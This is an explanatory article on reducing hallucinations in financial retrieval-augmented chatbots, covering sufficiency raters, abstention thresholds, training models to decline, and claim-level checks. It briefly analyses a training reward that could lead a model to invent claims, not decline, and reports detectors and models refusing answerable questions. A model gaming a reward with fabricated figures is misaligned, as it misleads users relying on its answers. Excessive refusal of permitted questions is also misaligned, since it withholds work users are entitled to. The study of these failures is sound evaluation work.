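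Chen and colleagues also ran the rater prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. They measured how often it scored a sufficient context above a matching insufficient one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50 percent. It averaged 78.4 percent over six datasets. This can't be compared with the 93 percent, because a rater that outputs only yes or no produces many ties.

GPT-6 Luna scored lowest, 67.6 percent, on a set of invented news stories with needed articles removed. This set resembles the Halden case because the remaining articles are on the same subject and contain plausible answers. On the same set, four methods that looked for signs of doubt in a small model's finished answer scored between 50.3 and 52.0 percent, barely better than chance.

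Chen and colleagues built a rater, RINSE, from three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage seems to offer an answer, and whether a small model's internal state resembles its usual state when the evidence is sufficient. RINSE averaged 83.7 percent and took 36.5 milliseconds per question. As a gate in front of the 12 models, it cut the share of questions they answered from 63.6 to 51.1 percent when the context was insufficient, and from 86.1 to 78.3 percent when it was sufficient. If 700 of 1,000 questions had sufficient context, the gate would block about 55 answers to those questions and about 38 answers to the 300 with insufficient context.

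A high score can also come from an easy test. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3 percent of the time just by counting the words each question shared with the passage. The same method scored 57.3 percent when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage.

The results in finance are less encouraging. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a financial reasoning benchmark, includes a detector that classifies questions as answerable or unanswerable. On 1,199 questions, about half of them answerable, it flagged 99.3 percent of the unanswerable ones as unanswerable, but also 53.3 percent of the answerable ones. Accuracy rose from 57.6 percent when the model answered every question to 85.9 percent when it answered only the 23.7 percent that the detector classified as answerable.

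### Adding the model's own confidence

Blocking every insufficient context would also block some correct answers, since the models that Joren and colleagues tested were often right without enough evidence. They therefore combined the rater's label with the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the probability that it is right. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether its answer was correct. For commercial models, where this would cost too much, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and kept the likelier one.
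2. FLAMe labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. Logistic regression, a standard method for turning several inputs into a probability, combines the two signals.
4. The system gives the answer only if the combined score reaches a chosen threshold.

With *p* for the model's confidence and *s* equal to 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the score can be written as

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1p+b_2s)}}$$

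The weights *b* come from fitting the formula to answers already marked right or wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and usually raises accuracy on those it still answers.

Adding the label raised accuracy among answered questions by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases, compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10 points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, and 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions at about 70 percent coverage. For Gemma on Musique, the fitted weight on the label was zero, so the label added nothing. Gemma answered only 18.4 percent of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think confidence alone predicted most of its errors.

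A drawback of this method in finance is that high confidence can outweigh an "insufficient" label, so a 9 percent margin that the model learned in training could still reach the user without a source. A bank that needs a source for every figure could require a "sufficient" label first and use confidence only to filter the answers that pass.

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that relies on confidence alone, for a RAG system used by customer support staff at Capital One, a US bank. A small network estimates whether each answer is correct from the answering model's internal activity. At one threshold, the filter withheld 29.9 percent of answers, and the share of correct answers rose from 90 percent before filtering to 95 percent among those that remained. At these rates, it would withhold about 65 wrong answers and 234 right ones out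 of every 1,000.

A looser threshold withheld 14.4 percent of answers and reached 94 percent accuracy, removing about 49 wrong answers and 95 right ones. The stricter threshold removes roughly 16 more wrong answers than the looser one, but also about 139 more right ones. These differences are approximate because the published figures are rounded. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the search had worked, although its recall at 10 was only 84 percent. They did not test separately whether the filter catches confident answers based on the wrong passage.

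### What a wrong answer and a refusal cost

Suppose that Halden's chatbot receives 1,000 questions. The context is sufficient for 700, of which the model would answer 90 percent correctly, and insufficient for 300, of which it would answer 30 percent correctly. If a rater labels 93 percent of each group correctly, the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are

$$\text{right}=0.93\cdot700\cdot0.9+0.07\cdot300\cdot0.3\approx592$$

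$$\text{wrong}=0.93\cdot700\cdot0.1+0.07\cdot300\cdot0.7\approx80$$

The last row of the table uses the error rates of the *FinExam-10K* detector instead.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 720 | 280 | 0 | 72% |
| Perfect rater | 630 | 70 | 300 | 90% |
| Rater with 93 percent accuracy | 592 | 80 | 328 | 88% |
| Rater with the *FinExam-10K* error rates | 295 | 34 | 671 | 90% |

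Even the perfect rater leaves 70 wrong answers, because the model sometimes misreads sufficient evidence. It also blocks 90 answers that would have been right but unsupported by the retrieved passages. The last rater declines twice as many questions as the 93 percent rater, yet the answers it allows are less than two percentage points more accurate. These figures assume that the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model also tends to make mistakes on the contexts that the rater misjudges, more of the answers the rater allows will be wrong.

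Whether a rater is worth using depends on the cost of a wrong answer, *w*, and the cost of a refusal, *r*, both measured against a correct answer. The 93 percent rater is better than answering everything if

$$80w+328r<280w$$

or when a wrong answer costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a refusal. Choosing the last rater over the 93 percent one makes sense only if a wrong answer costs at least 7.5 times as much.

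An analyst who gets a refusal may lose a few minutes opening Halden's 10-K. An invented margin could enter a valuation and go unnoticed until after an investment decision. Huang and colleagues argue that in financial customer support, too, a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer. A bank customer who is wrongly told that early repayment is free may owe a penalty, and is less able than an analyst to check the answer. But refusals can also harm customers. Someone asking how to block a stolen card needs an immediate answer or a direct route to a person. A bank could therefore set different thresholds for refusing different kinds of question.

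The rater's usefulness also depends on how often the search retrieves sufficient context. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions had insufficient context, the 93 percent rater would catch about 47 of them and wrongly block about 67 of the other 950.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A bank may want assurance that no more than, say, 5 percent of the answers it shows are wrong. Conformal methods set the threshold using a separate set of questions with known answers, called calibration data. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) looks for a threshold λ that satisfies

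$$\mathbb{E}[Z(\lambda)]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[S(\lambda)]\leq 0$$

Here *S* is 1 if the system shows its answer and 0 if it declines, *Z* is 1 if it shows a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. The condition means that at most a fraction α of the answers shown are wrong.

The error rate measured on a small calibration set can be lower than the true rate by chance. If the system shows 400 answers and 20 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could easily be 7 percent. An earlier method, COIN, allows for this by requiring an upper confidence limit on the error rate to stay below the target, which usually leads to a stricter threshold and more refusals.

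The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions. *FinAbstain* (2026), which applies selective answering to financial forecasts, warns that changes in market conditions weaken this assumption. A question-answering system could face the same problem when a bank launches a product or customers start asking about a new rule. The guarantee covers only the average error rate over all answers, so the rate for one type of question can be much higher.

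*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies these ideas to a model that looks for audit risks in SEC filings, such as weak internal controls or doubts about a company's survival. The model names each risk and quotes the passage that supports it. Software checks the quotation, and a conformal step tests whether the model's score clearly favours "risk" or "no risk". The system handles a filing automatically only if the score is clear and the output passes the checks, and it sends all other filings to a person.

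Of 310 test filings, the system flagged 76 automatically, cleared 182 and sent 52 (16.8 percent) for review. Five of the 258 automatic decisions (1.94 percent) were wrong. Liu and Chen report that all 182 cleared filings were correctly cleared, so the five errors must be among the 76 flagged ones, an error rate of 6.6 percent. Every automatic flag had a quotation that met the evidence rules, so those rules did not prevent the errors.

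Liu and Chen also required the system to meet a statistical bound on false automatic decisions before they would certify it, and it did not. They had only 99 filings for calibration, and even with no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate would be about 3 percent. The system can also treat a lack of evidence as a negative finding. In training, the correct output for a filing without admissible evidence was an empty list of risks, the same as for a filing with no risks. A cleared filing therefore means that the model found no supported risk in the sections it read, and the company may still have one.

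### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train the answering model to say "I don't know", but this can backfire. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on three versions of a 2,000-example dataset. The first kept all the original answers, the second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know", and the third did the same to 400 answers whose contexts the rater had labelled insufficient. The table shows the results on Musique.

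| Version of Mistral 7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for 400 insufficient contexts | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The "I don't know" examples led to more abstention than training on the original answers alone, but all three trained versions abstained less than the untrained model. On HotpotQA, abstention fell from 9.2 percent to between 0 and 2 percent.

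The training data may explain part of this. About 44 percent of the contexts in the HotpotQA training data were sufficient, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples lacked the evidence needed to answer. Changing 400 of those left about 720 that still trained the model to answer anyway. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favours answering over declining.

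A bank system had more success. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B on 98,648 examples. In 17,795 of them, taken from real banking conversations, the passages were on the right subject but lacked the answer, and the correct response was "I don't know". The researchers give the share of these examples as 22 percent, but that is their ratio to the other examples, and they make up 18 percent of the total. The researchers tried shares from 10 to 30 percent and found that above 26 percent the model refused too many answerable questions.

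On 258 test questions from three financial institutions, the trained model declined to answer 12 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the original Gemma and 20.2 percent for GPT-4.1. A refusal rate doesn't show whether the model declined the right questions. In a comparison of training methods, the best version declined about 34 questions, but only 56 percent of those refusals were correct, so about 15 were false refusals.

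The order of training also mattered. When Katerenchuk and colleagues mixed all the data, the model declined to answer 46.5 percent of the questions. When they trained it first on general financial examples and then on banking data that included the refusals, it declined 13.2 percent.

The results don't give a clear false acceptance rate. The mixed-data version correctly refused about 47 questions, so at least that many should have been unanswerable. The best version correctly refused only 19, which would mean it answered at least 28 questions it should have declined. But the high answer scores in the same comparison are possible only if there were far fewer unanswerable questions or the grading accepted answers to them.

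Chen and colleagues object more generally to training that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, because a model can learn to decline when its own memory fails rather than when the passages lack the evidence. It might still answer 9 percent for Halden from memory. Developers would also have to repeat the training for each new model, whereas a separate rater can work with any model.

### Partial answers and the next search

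The retrieved context for Halden contains one of the two figures the user needs, so a flat refusal would withhold useful information. A good partial answer would be: "Halden's revenue for fiscal 2025 was 4,200 million dollars. The retrieved documents do not give its operating income for that year, so I can't calculate the margin." It would cite the passage with the revenue figure and offer to search Halden's 2025 annual report. It should leave out the 2024 operating income unless the user asks about that year, because a hurried reader might divide it by the 2025 revenue, as the model did.

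A system can also use the missing item to direct its next search. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to judge whether the collected evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model fills in a short form that names the entity and the missing attribute. Software adds these words to the original question and searches again, for up to four rounds. For Halden, the form would contain "Halden Foods" and "operating income, fiscal 2025". The system could then search the income statement in the 2025 10-K, then the press release with the fourth-quarter results. Once it found the 378 million dollars, it could answer 9 percent.

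On HotpotQA, the method gave exactly the right answer to 43.3 percent of questions, compared with 32.7 percent for an earlier method that judged draft answers and used the same answering model and keyword search. But Li and colleagues have the model answer after the last round even if evidence is still missing. A financial system would need to return the partial answer at that point instead.

Recognising that evidence is missing is easier than requesting the right evidence. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills at 680 decision points from 104 real reviews of financial risk. At each point, the model received only the information the human reviewer had seen, and had to proceed or request one piece of evidence. The reviewers had requested evidence at 583 points and proceeded at 97.

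Qwen3.7-Max made a request at only 57.8 percent of the 583 points. When it did, it named something that was really missing 87.7 percent of the time, so it asked for the right evidence at about half of the points. The best model, Ling-2.6-1T, did so at about 80 percent. All 32 models in the comparison agreed with the reviewers' requests more often than with their decisions to proceed, by a median of 46 percentage points. Given an explicit choice between asking and proceeding, many models asked for more than the reviewers thought necessary. The reviewers' choices aren't the only defensible ones, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim they are.

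*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small general model to decline and then name the missing information or ask for it. In *RealFin*, most of the finance models failed to clearly identify what was missing from the exam questions.

Partial answers are hard to score. *MARO* (2026), a study of questions about Korean policy reports, compared several systems in repeated runs with 10 unanswerable and 90 answerable questions. One system declined all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones. In one run, another system hedged on 9 of the 10 unanswerable questions, acknowledging the gap and then adding related facts. Its score would be almost perfect if those replies counted as abstentions, but it would have a 90 percent false acceptance rate if they counted as answers. A fairer test would check whether the reply states that the requested figure is missing and whether the passages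 support everything else in it.

### Whether refusals make a system useless

A common objection to abstention is that people stop using a system that keeps declining to answer. An analyst who often has to open the filing anyway may prefer a tool that always answers, even if it sometimes invents figures. Some evidence supports this worry. The *FinExam-10K* detector blocks more than half of the answerable questions. In the K-FinHallu test, Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 questions, about 53 percent of those whose passages held the answer.

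A system that declines to answer can still search again, give the part of the answer that it can support, or pass the case to a person. VERA-8B sent about one filing in six to a person and processed the rest. Passing cases to people works only if someone has time to handle them.

Katerenchuk and colleagues compared their model with an older one in a live system at a large US credit union, using 3,297 customer queries from 2025. Both models used the same documents and search. The share of queries resolved without passing the customer to staff rose from 77.4 to 84.5 percent, so a model trained to decline can be more useful than its predecessor. The models also differed in size and other training, so the comparison doesn't show that training the model to decline caused the improvement. User satisfaction rose from 59.5 to 62.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

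A query may be counted as resolved even though the answer was wrong, because a customer who believes an invented repayment rule has no reason to ask for a member of staff. To find such cases, the credit union would have to compare a sample of resolved answers with the documents retrieved for them.

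## How are the claims in an answer checked against the retrieved text?

The raters described above judge the retrieved passages before the model writes an answer. They miss some insufficient contexts, and a model can also misread a sufficient one. A later check can compare the finished answer with the passages. Because one answer can mix true and invented statements, a careful check examines each statement separately.

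### Five claims in one answer

Suppose Halden's chatbot has the same two passages as before, one with revenue for 2025 and one with operating income for 2024. This time it gives a longer answer: "Halden Foods had revenue of 4,200 million dollars in fiscal 2025. Operating income rose to 462 million dollars from 426 million in 2024, giving an operating margin of 11 percent." FinGround, the system that Guo and colleagues built for financial answers, would handle this in four steps:

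1. It splits the answer into claims that a person could verify separately.
2. It finds the passage or table cell closest to each claim.
3. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. It keeps the supported claims and corrects, removes or flags the others.

| Claim | Type | What the passages give | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 was 4,200 million dollars | Numerical | 4,200 million | Supported |
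| Operating income in 2025 was 462 million | Numerical | No figure for 2025 | Unverifiable |
| Operating income in 2024 was 426 million | Numerical | 462 million | Contradicted |
| Operating income rose from 2024 to 2025 | Comparative | No figure for 2025 | Unverifiable |
| Operating margin in 2025 was 11 percent | Computational | One of the two inputs | Unverifiable |

FinGround has three more types of claim: temporal (the quarter in which revenue fell), entity-attribute (the name of the finance chief) and regulatory (the rule behind a disclosure). The type determines how the system checks a claim. For example, it looks up a numerical claim in a table but recalculates a computational one.

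Splitting an answer into claims can hide an error. If the software shortens the second claim to "operating income was 462 million dollars", the 2024 passage supports it, and the check misses the mistake behind the 11 percent. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* by writing each claim as an entity, a metric, a value and a time, and treating a claim that lacks any of the four as invalid. In their example, a document gives earnings per share of 70.86 yuan for the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai as of March 31, 2025, but a model gives the same figure for May 15.

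The second step also fails sometimes. Guo and colleagues estimate that their software matches about 13 percent of claims to the wrong evidence, and these mismatches affect the verdicts.

In the last step, FinGround searches again if it needs more evidence, rewrites only the faulty words, and cites the page or table cell. If three or more claims fail, it rewrites the whole answer, as it would for Halden. If the new search finds the 378 million dollars, the corrected answer reports a fall in operating income and a margin of 9 percent. If it finds nothing, the safe result is a partial answer like the one described earlier.

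Rewriting introduced new errors in 4.1 percent of the 300 rewritten claims that Guo and colleagues evaluated. In one, the original answer put the improvement in a company's operating margin at 3.2 percentage points. The rewrite changed it to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. For high-stakes uses, FinGround has a mode that removes claims that fail the check instead of rewriting them.

### Entailment models, prompted judges and trained detectors

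Developers can use several kinds of model to reach the verdict. An entailment model is a small model that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, which corresponds to the three verdicts. A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to compare the answer with the text, often by giving a score. A trained detector is a model that developers have adapted for this task using examples of grounded and hallucinated answers.

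Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, compared all of these on the same 755 answers to questions about company annual reports. Human reviewers had labelled 513 of the answers as grounded and 242 as hallucinated. The main measure was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here precision is the share of answers labelled grounded that are grounded, and recall is the share of grounded answers that receive the label. A program that labelled every answer as grounded would have a precision of 513/755, or 0.68, and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 0.81. The eight detectors had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.86, so on this measure even the best looks only slightly better than that program.

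The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative. It uses all four possible outcomes, with *TP* and *TN* for correct labels of "grounded" and "hallucinated", and *FP* and *FN* for wrong ones:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores about 0. The last column of the table gives the scores from a second test, in which the detectors also received facts that software had extracted from the page.

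| Detector | Kind | MCC, text only | MCC, text and extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Prompted judge | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted judge | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Vectara | Trained detector | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Lynx-8B | Trained detector | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| LettuceDetect | Trained detector, marks words | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| Qwen embeddings | Similarity of meaning | 0.317 | 0.288 |
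| Stella embeddings | Similarity of meaning | 0.304 | 0.264 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Entailment model | 0.177 | 0.117 |

With text only, the prompted judges did best. One of them, Qwen3-235B, had also written the answers, but GPT-OSS-120B, which had not, scored almost as high. The entailment model labelled 98 percent of the answers as grounded and caught only 13 of the 242 hallucinations. It had to compare each answer with a whole page, which is harder than comparing one claim with one passage. But Guo and colleagues found that general entailment models fail on ratios and margins even when given the right passage, because checking these figures requires a calculation.

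Every detector did worse when given the extracted facts. Each fact is a short record that links, say, a company to a figure and a period. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left the errors in these records, most commonly a wrong period. For Halden, the software might record 462 million dollars as the operating income for 2025 when the passage gives that figure for 2024. Kumar and colleagues found that prompted judges tend to follow a structured record over the text. Adding the records changed 20 of Qwen3-235B's verdicts from wrong to right and 93 from right to wrong.

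The similarity scores barely changed, so they ended up performing better than the judges. They are more robust but still weak, at 0.288 at best. They also seem poorly suited to catching the Halden error, since a sentence about 2024 operating income is very similar to one about 2025.

The labels may have lowered the scores of detectors given only the text. Reviewers marked an answer as hallucinated if the record behind it contained a wrong value, even when the text supported the answer, and a detector with only the text could not check the record. Only one reviewer labelled each answer. Kumar and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold on the same answers they used to score it, which favours the detector.

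### What claim checking achieved in FinGround

Guo and colleagues tested FinGround's detector on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which three finance experts had labelled each claim. The detector is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 3,200 examples labelled by GPT-4o. Its F1 score was 91.4 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of hallucinated claims that a detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated. GPT-4o, used as a detector, scored 95.0 percent but took 18 times as long per claim. Vectara's general detector scored 76.3 percent.

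Training on financial examples explains part of this lead. The score of Vectara's detector rose to 81.7 percent after Guo and colleagues adjusted it with 500 financial examples. They project that with the same 3,200 examples it would reach 86.2 percent, about 5 points behind FinGround.

The detector was weakest on numerical claims, with an F1 of 88.1 percent, and best on entity-attribute claims, with 95.6 percent. Small errors were the hardest to catch. Among 50 claims whose figures were within 5 percent of the correct value, it found only 71.4 percent. An answer that gives 385 million dollars when Halden's filing gives 378 million has an error of this size. About half of the false alarms came from hedged wording such as "approximately", and another 31 percent came from figures that a company had restated.

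A second set of tests measured the whole system, including its search and rewriting. The hallucination rate was the percentage of claims that were contradicted or unverifiable. FinGround's rate ranged from 3.6 to 4.9 percent on three sets of financial questions and averaged 4.1 percent. GPT-4o averaged 18.7 percent when prompted to reason step by step.

These are percentages of claims, and an answer usually contains several. The answers in the detector test averaged about four claims each. If each claim has a 4.1 percent chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

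$$1-(1-0.041)^4\approx0.15$$

or 15 percent. The true share would be lower if the errors tend to occur in the same answers.

FinGround also has a better search than the systems it was compared with, which could account for much of its lead. Guo and colleagues therefore gave the other systems FinGround's search and repeated the comparison on FinQA, the set of questions based on earnings reports.

| System | Hallucinated claims | Correct answers |
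|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original search | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's search | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround in full | 3.6% | 75.1% |

The better search removed 39 percent of GPT-4o's hallucinated claims. With the same search, FinGround's hallucination rate was 68 percent lower than GPT-4o's and up to 76 percent lower than the other systems'. This is good evidence that checking claims reduces hallucinations beyond what better retrieval achieves.

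But the checking did not produce more correct answers. GPT-4o with the better search was right slightly more often than FinGround, though the difference is within the margin of error. One possible reason is that removing an invented figure leaves a question unanswered, which lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, even though the user is better off without the invented figure. Another is that an answer can consist entirely of supported claims and still use the wrong line of a table.

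The 3.6 percent may also be too low. On each of the three sets, FinGround's hallucination rate was the same whether it rewrote the failed claims or removed them. Since rewriting sometimes introduces errors, the rate should have been a little higher with rewriting. The identical figures suggest that the rate doesn't count errors in the rewritten text.

### Claim checks as a training reward

FinGround checks an answer after the model has written it. Yin and colleagues use similar checks during training, so that the model learns to make fewer unsupported claims in the first place. Their method, RLFKV, has a second model, Qwen3-32B, split each practice answer into claims and compare every claim with the retrieved documents. The answer then earns two rewards:

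$$r_{\text{faith}}=e^{-\eta\min(n,\gamma)}\qquad r_{\text{info}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k\geq k_0\\ 0 & \text{if } k<k_0\end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of unsupported claims, η sets how quickly the reward falls as *n* grows, and γ caps the penalty. The second reward compares *k*, the number of claims in the answer, with *k*₀, the number the model made before training. Without this second reward, the model could avoid errors by saying very little. The total reward is the average of the two.

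Yin and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each and tested them on two sets of questions about financial data. GPT-4o graded each answer's faithfulness to the documents as 100, 60 or 0. The average grade rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points, for example from 90.2 to 93.3 for Qwen3-8B on questions about stocks, funds and the economy. When the researchers dropped the second reward, the answers contained fewer claims and got slightly lower faithfulness grades.

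Of the remaining errors, 55 percent were omissions of a date that the documents contained, and 28 percent were wrong dates or periods. The other 17 percent were numerical errors, mostly imprecise rounding.

When evidence is missing, this reward can favour invented claims over declining to answer or giving a partial answer. Suppose that before training the model made three claims about Halden's 2025 margin, none of them supported. If the model now declines to answer, it scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for information, for a total of 0.5. A partial answer with one supported claim also gets only 0.5. If the model invents three claims instead, it scores 1 for information and a small positive amount for faithfulness, so its total is above 0.5. Yin and colleagues measured faithfulness and the number of claims, but not whether the trained models declined to answer less often. Developers could avoid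 the problem by applying the information reward only when the retrieved context is sufficient.

### Answers that give themselves away

A detector's score also depends on how researchers wrote the hallucinations it has to find. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), a Goldman Sachs project, created a test with such hallucinations for long financial documents. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how PHANTOM works and examines its weaknesses.

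PHANTOM uses pieces of about 500 tokens from four kinds of SEC filing: annual reports, reports of significant events, mutual fund summaries and proxy statements. Llama 3.3 70B wrote faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about each piece, and experts checked some of them. PHANTOM then adds surrounding text from real filings to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

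Ji and colleagues found that models without special training detected hallucinations poorly in long contexts, and that training open models on PHANTOM improved detection. A company blog post by Thrift (2026), *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, reports F1 scores on the short contexts of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.882 for a Qwen3 reasoning model. The Llama score is hard to interpret because Llama had written the test answers.

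Chen, Zhu and Wang compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM without using a detector. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer was shorter than 28 words, and half of the faithful ones had 25 words or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and clear at least half of the faithful answers. It would reach an accuracy of at least 75 percent and an F1 of at least 0.80 without reading the filing. It would be useless in practice because it would miss short invented answers such as Halden's "11 percent".

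A high score on PHANTOM may therefore partly reflect the length of the answers. The test's hallucinations also vary little in type. Ji and colleagues classed 81.3 percent of them as misrepresentations of the source and only 0.8 percent as contradictions.

### Which errors a detector misses

To get more variety, Chen, Zhu and Wang had a model write nine types of hallucinated answers, starting from PHANTOM's questions. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers were hallucinated. They then ran a language-model detector and counted how many answers of each type it labelled as faithful.

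| Type of hallucination | Missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 6.8% |
| Temporal | 11.1% |
| Entity | 17.6% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Instruction drift | 28.5% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| Written in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |

If these rates held for Halden, the detector would miss about one in fifteen wrong figures and about one in four unsupported explanations, such as a claim that wheat prices caused the fall in the margin.

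Numerical errors were among the easiest for Chen, Zhu and Wang to catch, but they were the hardest for FinGround's detector. Chen, Zhu and Wang also found that answers further from the correct one escaped detection more often, while in FinGround, figures close to the truth were hard to detect as errors. Both findings can hold because Chen, Zhu and Wang measured distance mainly by wording. Replacing 378 with either 385 or 900 changes one word, but the numerical error is much larger with 900.

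Overall, the detector classified 80.2 percent of the answers correctly. A program that flagged every answer would have been correct 89 percent of the time, because 89 percent of the answers were hallucinated. The miss rates imply that the detector missed about 800 hallucinations and wrongly flagged only about 13 of the 431 other answers.

Chen, Zhu and Wang then wrote new instructions that split the task into two steps. The detector first classifies an answer as hallucinated or not, then labels the type of any hallucination. Accuracy on the first step rose to 95.6 percent, and the share of hallucinations labeled with the right type rose from 44.7 to 56.1 percent. The original detector had almost never used two of the nine labels, probably because its instructions did not list them. Some of the type-by-type comparisons are unreliable, because Chen, Zhu and Wang report in one place that the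 original detector caught all the temporal hallucinations and in another that it missed 11.1 percent of them.

A more serious problem with the 95.6 percent is that the new detector's first stage judges the answer against the correct answer, as well as the question and the source text. A system in use doesn't have the correct answer, and if it did, it could show that to the user. A detector given the correct figure of 9 percent can reject Halden's 11 percent without using any of the passages.

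The paper doesn't state whether the original detector also received the correct answer. If it didn't, the extra information could explain much of the improvement. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a test of altered financial texts, models did substantially better when they could also see the original text for comparison.

The detector's access to the correct answer might also explain why Chen, Zhu and Wang found no link between context length and the detector's misses, whereas Ji and colleagues found that longer contexts made detection harder. A detector that can compare two short answers has less need to search 30,000 tokens of a filing. This explanation is tentative because the length result comes from the original detector. Neither the 80.2 nor the 95.6 percent is a safe estimate of how a detector would perform with only the retrieved passages.

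### Correct refusals flagged as errors

Cho and colleagues gave their detectors only the conversation, the retrieved passages and the answer, which is what a working system would have. Their benchmark has 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated answers about Korean finance. They made most of the hallucinated answers by changing a few words of a good answer, so an answer's length is less of a clue to whether it is hallucinated than in PHANTOM.

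Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1, at 0.860. It caught 83.9 percent of the hallucinations, and 88.3 percent of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. GPT-5 scored 0.823 and GPT-4o scored 0.733. Half of the answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.667. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly every answer and scored 0.674.

The benchmark includes 39 false acceptances, the same kind of error as Halden's 11 percent. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 30 of them and GPT-5 caught 32.

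The detectors had more trouble recognising when a refusal to answer was justified. In a test with separate labels for justified and unjustified refusals, GPT-5 recognised 90.4 percent of the unjustified refusals but only 34.6 percent (18 of 52) of the justified ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 59.6 percent of the justified refusals. Cho and colleagues conclude that these models treat refusal itself as a sign of a bad answer.

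This could defeat the purpose of teaching a model to abstain. Suppose Halden's chatbot replies that the documents don't give the 2025 operating income. If the detector flags this as an error and the system asks for a new answer, the next attempt may contain an invented figure. One matching passage is enough to support an ordinary claim, but to label the refusal correctly, a detector has to establish that none of the passages contains the figure. A developer could instead send refusals to a sufficiency rater, which is designed to check whether the passages contain the information needed to answer.

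Training helped here too. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,624 examples to state whether the passages contained the evidence before judging the answer. The trained model recognised 84.6 percent of the justified refusals, and its overall accuracy in this test was 89.6 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for GPT-5. Without the intermediate reasoning, its accuracy was 82.2 percent. The training examples used different institutions' documents from the test but were produced by the same automated method, so the model may have learned how that method produces errors.

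### From a test score to a working system

Suppose that Halden's chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its detector, with the same error rates as in the Korean test. It caught 83.9 percent of the hallucinated answers, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the faithful ones. In the test, half of the answers were hallucinated. With *h* for the share of hallucinated answers in use, the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated is

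$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.839\,h}{0.839\,h+0.111\,(1-h)}$$

If 10 percent of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the detector catches 84 of them, misses 16 and wrongly flags about 100 good answers, so more than half of its warnings are false. If 21.9 percent are hallucinated, the rate Cho and colleagues estimated for the chatbot in their field test, about a third of the warnings are false. Analysts who keep finding nothing wrong in flagged answers may start to ignore the warnings, even though the detector is no worse than it was in the test.

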